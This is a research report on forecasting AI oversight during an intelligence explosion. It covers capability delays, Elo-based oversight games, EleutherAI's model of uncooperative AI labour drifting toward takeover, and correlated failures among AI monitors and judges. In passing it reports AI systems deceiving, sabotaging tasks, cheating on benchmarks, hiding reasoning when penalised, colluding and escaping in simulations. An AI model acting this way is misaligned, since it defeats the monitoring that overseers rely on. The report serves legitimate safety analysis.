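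A hypothetical race between AI capability and human oversight shows how much the minimum matters. In this example, oversight starts level with capability and doubles once a year, and humans lose control once capability is three doublings ahead.

| Shortest possible doubling | Capability at year 4 | Capability at year 5 | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | No value | Just before year 4 |
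| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | Month 50 |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | Month 57 |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | Year 7 |
| 12 months | 8 times | 16 times | Never |

A minimum delay of three months makes growth finite and gives people about nine extra months. A six-month minimum gives them three extra years. All the minimum delays remove the singularity, so people can infer almost nothing from its absence about how much time they have. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI developers to report their generation times, and the table is a good argument for doing so.

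### What delays do in two recent preprints

Two preprints from September and October 2026 build delays into fuller models. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from Jones's equation with AI doing all the research. They then assume that each improvement immediately makes new ideas harder to find, but adds to research labour only after a fixed deployment delay. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents software from reaching infinity at a finite date. A version in which ideas arrive at random times does not reach infinity either.

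For illustration, they use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 (so r is 1.386), with an initial growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Without a delay, the software level becomes infinite after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, a numerical solution puts software at only about ten times its starting level by then, about fifty times after two years, and several thousand times after three. In the long run, the logarithm of the software level doubles every 6.37 months. At that pace, software that has improved a millionfold will have improved a trillionfold a little over six months later.

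The 16.65-month figure deserves little weight because it depends on the value chosen for λ. Growth models usually cap λ at 1, and with a λ of 0.3 and the same r, the undelayed equation reaches infinity after about 78 months. The proof that a delay prevents the equation from reaching infinity does not depend on these values, but it requires all AI labour to pass through the delay. Li and colleagues say it does not cover systems with an additional instant feedback channel. Their model also leaves out limits on computing power and data, and they do not offer the dates as forecasts.

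Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small gain in AI's research ability grows or dies away over successive development cycles. His answer is a ratio:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* measures how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, and χ (chi) is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, integration and the training of the next system. The difficulty σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Burtsev notes that this condition is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derive.

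In one of his scenarios, a is 3, and capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. At the start, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. At a capability of 0.2, less of each gain is lost in development, and R is about 1.06. By 0.5, further progress is so much harder that R has fallen back to about 0.75. Self-amplifying progress can therefore begin and end within one research approach, long before reaching any ultimate limit.

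R does not include the delay, but the delay limits how fast gains can grow once R is above 1, because a small extra gain can multiply by at most R during each delay. With the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes and an R of 1.06, a small extra gain could grow by at most 6% in six months, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

Feedback can speed up progress considerably even when R stays below 1. In Burtsev's weakest feedback scenario, R never reaches 1, yet AI with broad human-level competence arrives 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback, and AI far beyond that level arrives 22 years earlier. In his strongest scenario, the time between those two levels shrinks from 72 years to 0.45 years. This is shorter than the half-year delay, so even a fixed delay does not guarantee people one full development cycle in which to respond. The scenarios show what the equations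 can produce, not what is likely, because Burtsev chose the values of a to give different outcomes and nobody has directly estimated a, χ or σ. He sets the basic pace so that human-level AI arrives in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with some expert surveys.

### Danger at finite speeds

Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the world would get a decade of progress every year, but the growth curve would keep its shape and there would be no singularity. He considers a more complicated path plausible. Growth would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, hold at a constant and much higher rate once that time reaches its minimum, and level off as capability nears a ceiling. Overseers would have to cope with the fast middle period whether or not a ceiling came later.

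Slower growth does not guarantee that oversight keeps up. Li and colleagues construct a case in which developers move an ever larger share of AI labour from capability research to oversight, just enough to turn a singularity into ordinary exponential growth. By the time capability has risen about 22,000-fold, more than 99% of AI labour works on oversight, but oversight has improved only about 208-fold if it started at the same level as capability. This result depends on their assumption that oversight research gets harder very quickly, for which they offer no data. The case disproves the claim that preventing a singularity is always enough for oversight to keep up, but it does not show that oversight would fall behind in practice.

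METR's time horizon resembles an engineer's measure of the average time between failures. Ord notes that such a measure can become infinite simply because a system stops making mistakes on a given kind of task. An AI system with an infinite time horizon could still be poor at everything the test doesn't cover. A risk model that treats an infinite time horizon as the threshold for losing control could therefore overstate the risk.

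Loops and delays affect different parts of a forecast, so errors about them need not cancel. Leaving out the chip loops understates speed mainly in later years, because those loops take so long to respond. Ignoring delays overstates speed, especially near the end of the curve, where a continuous equation predicts unlimited improvement within a few weeks. A modeller who adds the delays back, but then sets the risk to zero because growth no longer becomes infinite, can end up with a less accurate forecast than before. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum delay, ignoring the delay puts the loss of control about nine months too early, while treating finite growth as safe means not predicting it at all.

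## How models represent human control

In the invented race between AI capability and human oversight, oversight doubled every year regardless of what the AI systems did. A serious risk model needs to include the effect of AI systems on oversight, because they might strengthen it by helping with it, weaken it by evading it, or produce more work than anyone can check.

It is hard to say what a model of human control should measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen or narrow this gap, and a company with enough staff and tools to oversee its research may still skip the work to save time or money. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) subtract society's capacity to monitor and interrupt AI systems from the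 capabilities of those systems. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the subtraction is only shorthand until both do. Control could also remain adequate as this difference grows, if the existing safeguards had margin to spare.

Without a measure of human control, modellers give control a fixed probability of holding, let its success rate fall as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, or simulate a race between oversight and the behaviour that escapes it.

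### A fixed probability

The simplest version appears in the closing pages of a paper by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. Suppose that control faces a test at regular intervals, such as each time a developer hands work to a more capable AI system, and that each test has the same probability p of ending in a permanent loss of control. If the tests come every τ (tau) months, the chance of still having control after t months is:

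(1 − p)^(t/τ)

Engels and colleagues call the time at which this chance reaches 50% the control half-life. With a p of 10%, it is about 6.6 tests, or 3.3 years if tests come every six months and less than seven months if they come monthly. An intelligence explosion would shorten the interval between tests, so a modeller who assumes a fixed risk per year instead of per test understates the effect of speed.

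A constant p also leaves out any effect of capability on the difficulty of control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) relaxes the same assumption for human extinction. In one of its cases, the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster economic growth raises the risk sooner. This effect is fairly weak. If consumption starts from the level at which the risk is zero, the economy has to grow four times as fast to halve the expected time until extinction. With a constant yearly risk, growth would not affect that time.

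### A success rate that depends on the capability gap

The main purpose of the paper by Engels and colleagues was to measure how oversight succeeds or fails when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an attacker who tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
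- In Debate, a judge decides between two AI debaters who argue for opposite answers to a question.
- In Backdoor Code, the attacker hides a fault in a computer program and the overseer inspects the program for it.
- In Wargames, an AI system at a fictional company tries to escape while another tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who succeeded.

Engels and colleagues used the results to give each model two ratings, one as an overseer and one as an attacker, under the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the attacker's rating minus the overseer's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point disadvantage gives it about 9%. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

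More capable models were better overseers in all four games, but the effect on attackers varied. In Debate and Wargames, attackers hardly improved with general ability. In Mafia, they improved more slowly than overseers did. Attackers gained more than overseers only in Backdoor Code, where stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked but were no better at hiding a working one.

When the attacker's general ability is 400 points above the overseer's, the estimated rate of successful oversight is 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but it is close to the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

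These estimates already include the best use of intermediate systems. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every step must succeed. Whether this helps depends on the overseers' starting advantage. Suppose that overseers rate 400 points above attackers of equal general ability, and that greater ability raises both ratings equally. An attacker 400 points more able is then an even match, so direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate system midway in ability, the overseer has a 76% chance at each of two steps and a 58% chance of passing both. If overseers have no starting advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step version only 6%.

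Replacing a fixed probability of successful oversight with one that depends on the gap between the overseer and the systems it checks can greatly change an estimate. Suppose an overseer starts 400 rating points ahead of those systems and loses 200 points a year. Its chance of success is 91% in the first year, then 76%, 50%, 24% and 9%, so it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding in all five years. A modeller who measured 91% in the first year and kept it fixed would estimate that chance at 62%.

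Assuming a fixed success rate for oversight can also overstate the risk. If overseers and attackers improve together, so the gap in general ability stays the same, the fitted lines for Mafia, Debate and Wargames imply that oversight gets easier over time. Whether the assumption overstates or understates the risk depends on how far the systems that developers trust lag behind their best ones, and on whether real oversight resembles Debate or Backdoor Code.

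The games cannot settle the second question. Engels and colleagues instructed models to play the attacker, and those models may behave differently from one whose training made it uncooperative. Role-playing an escape is also far easier than escaping. The players included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now several generations old. The study is good evidence that the relation between capability and oversight varies from task to task, so risk models should not use a single curve for all tasks. Its percentages are very poor estimates of a real company's chance of keeping control.

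### A race between oversight and what escapes it

A model in which the success rate of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the AI still takes the overseer as given. But if AI systems do the research, they also build the next generation of monitors, and systems that have escaped correction can help produce successors that escape it too. To represent this, a model needs equations in which today's oversight affects tomorrow's.

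*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as something that needs continuing maintenance. A fixed amount of oversight sustains alignment only up to some limit, beyond which alignment decays unless institutions keep adding oversight. EleutherAI's model, mostly the work of David Johnston, describes this process in much more detail.

EleutherAI's model divides AI labour into competing cooperative and uncooperative pools, which both tend to produce successors like themselves. It divides the labour by task rather than by AI system, so a system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools. Behaviour counts as uncooperative if sufficiently mature audits would flag it in retrospect, even if nobody notices it at the time.

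Leakage is the uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI labour and human developers produce by accident. Self-propagation measures how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and a value of 1 means both do so equally well. Observability is the fraction of current misbehaviour that existing monitoring covers. Developers can fix only the misbehaviour they have observed, and they do so at the fix rate, ρ (rho).

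Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and let h be the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. With k for leakage, s for self-propagation and f for the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both observed and fixed, the new uncooperative labour is:

U = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − q) + k × h + s × q]

The three terms in the square brackets are leakage from cooperative AI, leakage from humans and self-propagation. (The model allows humans and AI to have different leakage rates, but EleutherAI's central estimate sets them equal.) If T is all new AI labour of both kinds, minus the work that filters throw away, the share changes according to:

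change in q per unit of growth = γ × (U/T − q)

The uncooperative share of AI labour rises if a larger fraction of new labour than of existing labour is uncooperative. The constant γ (gamma) reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones, but does not affect the share's final value. One unit of growth is the time in which total AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.72, or 1.44 doublings.

The fraction f is observability multiplied by ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ/(1 + ρ) is the proportion of observed faults that developers have fixed once that proportion has stabilised. Observability changes because human and cooperative AI labour add to monitoring, while growing automation and uncooperative labour add to what monitoring misses. Automation does so by creating more activity to watch. EleutherAI represents the effect of uncooperative labour with a single parameter, set at 2, so a unit of uncooperative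 labour does twice as much to evade monitoring as a unit of cooperative labour does to build it.

### The calibration and the 25% result

To estimate today's uncooperative share, EleutherAI starts from an observed rate of 2.5%, based on evidence from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI, which monitors its models' reasoning in real use, has reported deception rates from about 4.8% for o3 down to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Google DeepMind's Gram audits, Gemini models sabotaged about 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks, though the rate fell to fractions of a percent in more natural scenarios.

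EleutherAI has no direct measurement of observability. In artificial tests, monitors caught between about 30% and 90% of the AI agents that were carrying out hidden side tasks, and EleutherAI uses 50% as its central value. At that value, an observed rate of 2.5% implies a true rate of 5%. The true rate would be about 8% if observability were 30%, and about 3% if it were 90%.

EleutherAI assumes that leakage and correction balance at today's 5%, and from this derives a leakage rate of 6.2%. It sets self-propagation at 1, on the weak grounds that each pool can copy any strategy the other finds for reproducing itself. It also estimates that AI now speeds up AI development by about 20%, which makes human labour five times as large as AI labour.

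On these central estimates, the uncooperative share rises from 5% and levels off at about 25%. The table shows why, using EleutherAI's numbers in the equations to calculate the new labour for every 100 units of existing AI labour.

| | Today | Share still 5%, but human labour negligible | Where the share settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 36.9 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Self-propagation | 5.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 |
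| Removed by fixes | 11.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| New uncooperative labour | 30.2 | 7.8 | 24.1 |
| All new labour | 592 | 98 | 96 |
| Uncooperative share of new labour | 5% | 8% | 25% |

Most misbehaviour today comes from leakage, because humans still do most of the work. As AI labour grows, the human contribution and its leakage shrink relative to it, while the uncooperative pool's reproduction of itself matters much more. The uncooperative share of new labour therefore rises to 8%, which pulls the total uncooperative share above 5%. Observability then falls from 50% to about 34% as uncooperative labour accumulates. If observability stayed at 50%, the same equations would give a final uncooperative share of about 16%, so the loss of observability accounts for nearly half of the rise from 5% to 25%.

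If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, it equals human labour after about a year. The share rises slowly, passing 10% roughly 1.4 years after that point and reaching 20% more than five years after it.

EleutherAI keeps human labour constant in this model, so its weight relative to AI labour halves each time AI labour doubles and eventually approaches zero. Changing the humans' leakage or their skill at monitoring therefore cannot keep the long-run share below 10%. In practice, humans also have authority, such as the power to refuse to deploy a system, which doesn't shrink just because AI systems do more of the work. Omitting this authority probably makes the model too pessimistic, at least while the people who have it can still tell when to use it.

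### Four changes that bring the share below 10%

EleutherAI varies one parameter at a time to see what would keep the uncooperative share under its 10% threshold for high risk. Any one of these changes is enough:

- leakage of about half the central estimate, or roughly 3% instead of 6.2%;
- self-propagation below 0.7 instead of 1;
- about three times as much monitoring relative to the growth of AI;
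- a fix rate about six times as high.

EleutherAI regards the first two mainly as ways the world could turn out easier to manage than it estimated, and the last two as things developers could achieve with more investment. Better monitoring helps more than better fixing because developers can only fix misbehaviour they observe. Even an extremely high fix rate would only reduce the share to about 8%, since half or more of the misbehaviour would remain unseen.

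At the central estimates, leakage alone cannot bring about a high-risk outcome, because the share of uncooperative labour would never get much above 5% if that labour did not reproduce. The value of self-propagation therefore matters a great deal, and EleutherAI says it is among the hardest to measure. It cites an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that uncooperative systems would probably spread better than cooperative ones, but leaves the question open.

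Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, try to derive from natural selection when AI systems would help humans. In their model, AI systems that help humans give up resources they could have used to reproduce. Helpful behaviour can still spread, because AI systems that share the same technology may fail together, and humans can choose to restore the families of systems that have helped them. If humans cannot judge accurately enough which systems deserve restoring, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even if AI systems cannot restore themselves. Once AI systems can restore themselves well enough, selection favours no helpful behaviour even if humans judge perfectly.

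In EleutherAI's terms, self-propagation would start low and rise as AI systems became less dependent on humans. Fixing it at 1 could be too pessimistic for the early years and too optimistic for later ones. Lo and Zhao's result depends on a mechanism that nobody has yet observed in real AI development, so it supports letting self-propagation vary in a model but not picking a particular value.

Their analysis also casts doubt on the sixfold increase in the fix rate. They find that when human evaluation is imperfect, moderate penalties favour genuine compliance, but very strong penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply. They cite an experiment in which penalising the misbehaviour visible in AI models' reasoning led the models to conceal it. In EleutherAI's model, correction never leads to concealment. If more aggressive fixing reduced observability, part of its benefit would disappear.

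### Why takeoff speed cancels out

The equation for q does not include calendar time, so takeoff speed cannot change the share's path. EleutherAI's derivation takes three steps.

Let A be total AI labour, and let g be a factor that determines how quickly new labour appears. The factor may change over time or depend on A. If we ignore the replacement of old systems for now, uncooperative labour grows at a rate of g × A × U, and total labour at a rate of g × A × T.

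The uncooperative share is uncooperative labour divided by total labour. By the quotient rule, its rate of change is g × (U − q × T).

Total labour grows at a proportional rate of g × T. Dividing the change in the share by this rate gives U/T − q, which does not depend on g.

Suppose, for example, that a company has 100 units of AI labour, of which 5 are uncooperative, and adds another 100, of which 8 are uncooperative. The uncooperative share is now 13 out of 200, or 6.5%, whether the new units arrived over five months or five days.

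The algebra is correct, but the result holds only if everything that affects U and T speeds up along with AI labour. Growth in monitoring speeds up this way in EleutherAI's model because AI labour produces most of it. EleutherAI warns that takeoff speed would reappear in the equations if the difficulty of observing AI systems grew with calendar time. It also concedes that replacing old systems might not keep up with automation if some steps run at a human pace. The same objection applies to the fix rate, with larger consequences.

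### When fixing runs on human time

EleutherAI estimates the fix rate from audits in Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents the company publishes about new models. Each card applies one audit to several generations of models. Across five cards, the score for known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months. EleutherAI divides the doubling time of AI labour, about five months, by this halving time and gets a ρ of about 1.27 from the unrounded figures. The doubling time is uncertain. It is about seven months when estimated from growth in AI companies' revenue and three when estimated from growth in effective computing power.

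The fix rate, ρ, is the time AI labour takes to double divided by the time developers take to halve the number of known faults. Keeping it constant means assuming that if AI labour doubles twice as fast, developers will also fix known faults twice as fast. But the four-month figure for halving faults comes from a period when AI sped up development by only about 20%, by EleutherAI's own estimate. Finding the cause of a fault, agreeing on a remedy, retraining a system and approving its release may still take about as long as they do now. If the halving time stays at four months while AI labour comes to double every two and a half months, ρ falls to about 0.63.

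EleutherAI reports that a fix rate below its central estimate leads to full takeover in the model, meaning that nearly all AI labour becomes uncooperative. It does not connect this result with takeoff speed. This report infers that connection from EleutherAI's equations, along with the results in the next table, which keep leakage and the other central estimates unchanged.

| AI labour doubles every | Fix rate (ρ) | Long-run uncooperative share |
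|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 2.5 | About 15% |
| 5 months | 1.27 | About 25% |
| 4 months | 1.0 | About a third |
| Just over 3 months | 0.8 | About half |
| 2.5 months | 0.63 | Nearly all |

The deterioration is more gradual at first than EleutherAI's wording suggests, but doubling the speed is still enough for full takeover. The table also shows that slowing down would help, which it can't do in the original model. If fixing takes human time, treating speed as irrelevant makes the model understate the risk of a fast explosion and overstate the risk of a slow one. EleutherAI's simulation keeps ρ at 1.27 in every run, so it doesn't show this effect.

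A much cruder model has this dependence on speed built into it. *systems dynamics model for pausing ai*, a write-up of a 2026 project on AI governance, describes a contest between a growing capacity and something that limits it. The following pair of equations behaves in the same way:

rate of change of capacity = a × (capacity − limiter)

rate of change of limiter = b × (capacity − limiter)

The gap between the two grows at the rate a − b. If b is larger than a, as when a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the gap closes and capacity levels off. If a is larger, as when it doubles to 0.8 and b stays at 0.5, capacity grows exponentially. The project's members chose the structure largely from their own beliefs about cause and effect and have not tested how sensitive it is, so their model offers no evidence about the real values of a and b. But it shows that the cancellation in EleutherAI's model results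 from that model's assumptions and is not a general feature of races.

### Whether AI can speed up the fixing

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the best reason to think that fixing may keep pace. In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

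The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. It is still impressive that an agent costing about $4 an hour could do this work at all, when the researchers received $150 an hour.

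These results are relevant to the fix rate but much less so to observability, because every failure in the study had already been identified and had public benchmarks before the agents started. In EleutherAI's model, repairing such faults faster could prevent the slide towards takeover, but could not by itself bring the share below about 8%. Developers also have to train, test and release their largest systems with the fix, which takes longer than half an hour on a single chip.

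*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rest of alignment research will be much harder to speed up. It includes tasks that have no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways, such as deciding what a test on today's systems implies about a far more capable successor. AI agents trained to satisfy human reviewers would make the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss, even if the agents were not trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment research a developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

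EleutherAI's model does not include fixes that developers wrongly believe have worked, but its equations can give a rough idea of their effect. If a quarter of all future fixes did nothing and nobody noticed, the effective fix rate would fall from 1.27 to about 0.72, and the uncooperative share would keep rising until it approached 100%. The share of fixes that fail unnoticed is hard to estimate for the reason Bowkis and colleagues give. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by secretly using benchmark data, but that figure excludes undetected cheating.

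### Assumptions that raise the estimate

The assumption most likely to make the 25% figure too high is that all misbehaviour is self-propagating. EleutherAI assumes this because it expects misbehaviour to spread more effectively in the future. Today, when an AI system lies about having finished a task, the lie usually doesn't influence how developers train the next system.

If only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on, the uncooperative share settles at around 1.5% instead of the central result of 25%, because a small uncooperative pool does too little to reduce observability to start the feedback behind that result. Changing the assumption about how much misbehaviour passes itself on affects the result more than halving the leakage or tripling the monitoring does, yet the evidence for it is weaker than for the observed misbehaviour or the fix rate. Quoting the 25% figure without this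 assumption therefore slightly misrepresents the forecast its makers hold.

All correction in the model depends on observation, and this assumption may also raise the risk estimate. Developers can limit what an AI system can do, or have a trusted system redo part of its work, without first catching it misbehaving. EleutherAI says its model represents such control techniques poorly. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that the worst outcomes may also be less likely while AI still relies on people. In that model, if AI systems cannot recover from failures by themselves, a shrinking human population weakens the AI population too, which keeps AI from eliminating humanity.

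Assuming constant leakage could bias the result in either direction. Leakage might fall if AI developers turned out to be more careful than human ones, and at half the central estimate the share stays below 10%. It might rise if more capable systems pursue more ambitious goals, which conflict with more of the limits developers try to impose. For example, a system told to increase the company's market share has many more reasons to mislead its developers than one told to score well on a benchmark. EleutherAI replies that its evidence already comes partly from tests with conflicting incentives, and that treating all misbehaviour as self-propagating builds in a large rise.

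A sudden jump would be far more dangerous than a gradual rise. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress, one generation of AI researchers is merely unreliable and the next is thoroughly misaligned. EleutherAI represents this as leakage of 90%, which it infers from the story's prose. Developers would then need to raise both the fix rate and monitoring thirtyfold just to hold the uncooperative share slightly above 10%.

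## Safeguards that fail together

EleutherAI's model represents all monitoring with one number, observability. A real company would have several safeguards, perhaps an AI monitor that watches its research agents, tests before release and a human audit. A modeller then has to estimate how often all of them miss the same problem. Suppose each safeguard misses one dangerous act in ten, and any one of them can stop the act. Multiplying the three failure rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

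This answer is right only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the general rule that the chance of two events both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. She warns that failure may be much more likely than an assumption of independence implies.

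### The beta factor

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear power plants, which have backups for their most important equipment. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) explains that the method has to account for external events and human errors that affect several components at once. When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

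The simplest standard correction is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each component's failures that come from a cause disabling all the similar components too. If each of three safeguards has a failure rate of p, the chance that all three fail is approximately:

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³

With a p of 10% and a β of 10%, the shared cause contributes 1% and independent failures contribute 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying the three safeguards' failure probabilities. If the first safeguard fails, the second fails 18% of the time instead of 10%. If both fail, the third fails 59% of the time.

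Adding more safeguards of the same kind hardly helps. Ten safeguards would all fail one time in ten billion if they were independent, but 1% of the time with a β of 10%. Halving β lowers the chance that three safeguards all fail to about 0.6%, which is a larger reduction than adding seven more safeguards would give. The error from assuming independence also accumulates when control is tested repeatedly. With one test a month, a 0.1% risk per test adds up to 1.2% in a year, and a 1.1% risk adds up to 12%.

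Assuming independence overstates the risk, however, when every safeguard has to work, as in nested oversight. The 58% chance of passing two steps in the earlier example came from multiplying 76% by itself. If the two steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 76%. A modeller therefore needs to know whether one working safeguard is enough or all of them have to work.

In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that separately written programs can have common-cause failures. They tested 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some software engineers had hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote, assuming that the teams would make different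 mistakes. Anyone who multiplied the versions' failure rates would have been much too confident in the vote.

AI coding agents have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with five coding agents and 23 AI models, producing 48 versions in three programming languages. They again found substantial common-mode failure.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

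*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which of seven conditions could make each of seven alignment techniques fail. The conditions include early deception by the AI system, collusion between systems, and extreme or sudden gains in capability.

Three of the techniques are easy to add to today's training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. One trains a model on human ratings of its output, another trains it on ratings by AI, and the third trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. Deception, sudden capability gains and dangerous generalisation from training could undermine all three. A company that used all of them would have much less protection than three independent safeguards would provide.

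Other combinations look less likely to fail together. Debate between AI systems could expose deception but is vulnerable to collusion. Representation engineering, which alters the internal patterns associated with concepts such as honesty, resists collusion but may fail to expose deception. Dung and Mai mark only one weakness for both, dangerous generalisation, which threatens six of the seven techniques.

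Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they based it on the literature rather than on experiments. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Finding a shared weakness also isn't enough to estimate β, which depends on how often the weakness causes failure. But their results cast doubt on treating β as constant. They list four techniques as vulnerable to extreme or sudden capability gains, which an intelligence explosion would produce. Faster growth could therefore make a joint failure more likely, even if every safeguard had worked well before.

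### AI models with the same errors

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI models make the same mistakes. It introduces a score for how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. A score of zero means they agree no more often than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the models being judged. They also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and found that the stronger model gained less when the two were more alike. When they compared 130 models, they found that more capable models made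 more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

The last result matters most for an intelligence explosion, because monitors could become worse backups for each other as they improve. Suppose the failure rate of each of the three safeguards falls from 10% to 5%, but β rises from 10% to 40%. The chance that all three fail then rises from 1.1% to 2%. These numbers are invented, and Goel and colleagues did not show that similarity causes poor oversight. They also measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, a very different task from detecting sabotage.

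*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, but they were also more similar between accurate models, even after adjusting for company.

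Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, the standard estimate is n / (1 + (n − 1) × c). In one of them, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those items were probably ambiguous, since "wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. But the panel was also worth only about two judges on a second kind of task, which had definite answers.

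Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time when choosing the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even though each model was built by a different company.

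The table applies these correlations to the three hypothetical safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. It assumes that all the correlation comes from causes that disable all three at once. If some causes disable only two, the chance that all three fail is lower.

| Correlation between failures | Implied β | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0% | 0.1% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 0.21 (Hossain and colleagues, ten open-weight judges) | 23% | 2.3% |
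| 0.39 (Kohli, nine judges) | 42% | 4.2% |
| 0.56 (Hossain and colleagues, three frontier judges) | 59% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 10% |

A β of 10% therefore looks optimistic for safeguards that all rely on AI judgement. The same correction applies to observability. Two monitors that each cover 50% of misbehaviour together cover 75% if their failures are independent, but only 61% if their failures have a correlation of 0.56.

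Real defences show the same pattern, though its cause is less clear. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. All 15 pairs that the researchers could measure failed together more often than chance, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 71% of the association came from some harmful behaviours being easier to elicit than others. The researchers had expected the shared failures to come from the underlying model, which was the same for every defence. Shared difficulty is as dangerous as a shared model, but a company can't remove it simply by buying its monitor from another developer.

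### Shared causes in an intelligence explosion

A company that automates its research will be tempted to use its best model for everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a risk of having one model family write, defend and test software. The builder may introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for. Using a monitor from a different family may help less than people expect. In Kohli's study, the correlation between two models' errors was only 0.05 higher when the models came from the same family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect among 15 models that estimated numerical quantities.

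Overlapping training data could explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, though the studies do not establish this. Similar training methods could also explain it. In an intelligence explosion, developers might train new models on the output of earlier ones, so a mistake in one generation could spread to both the next research system and its monitor.

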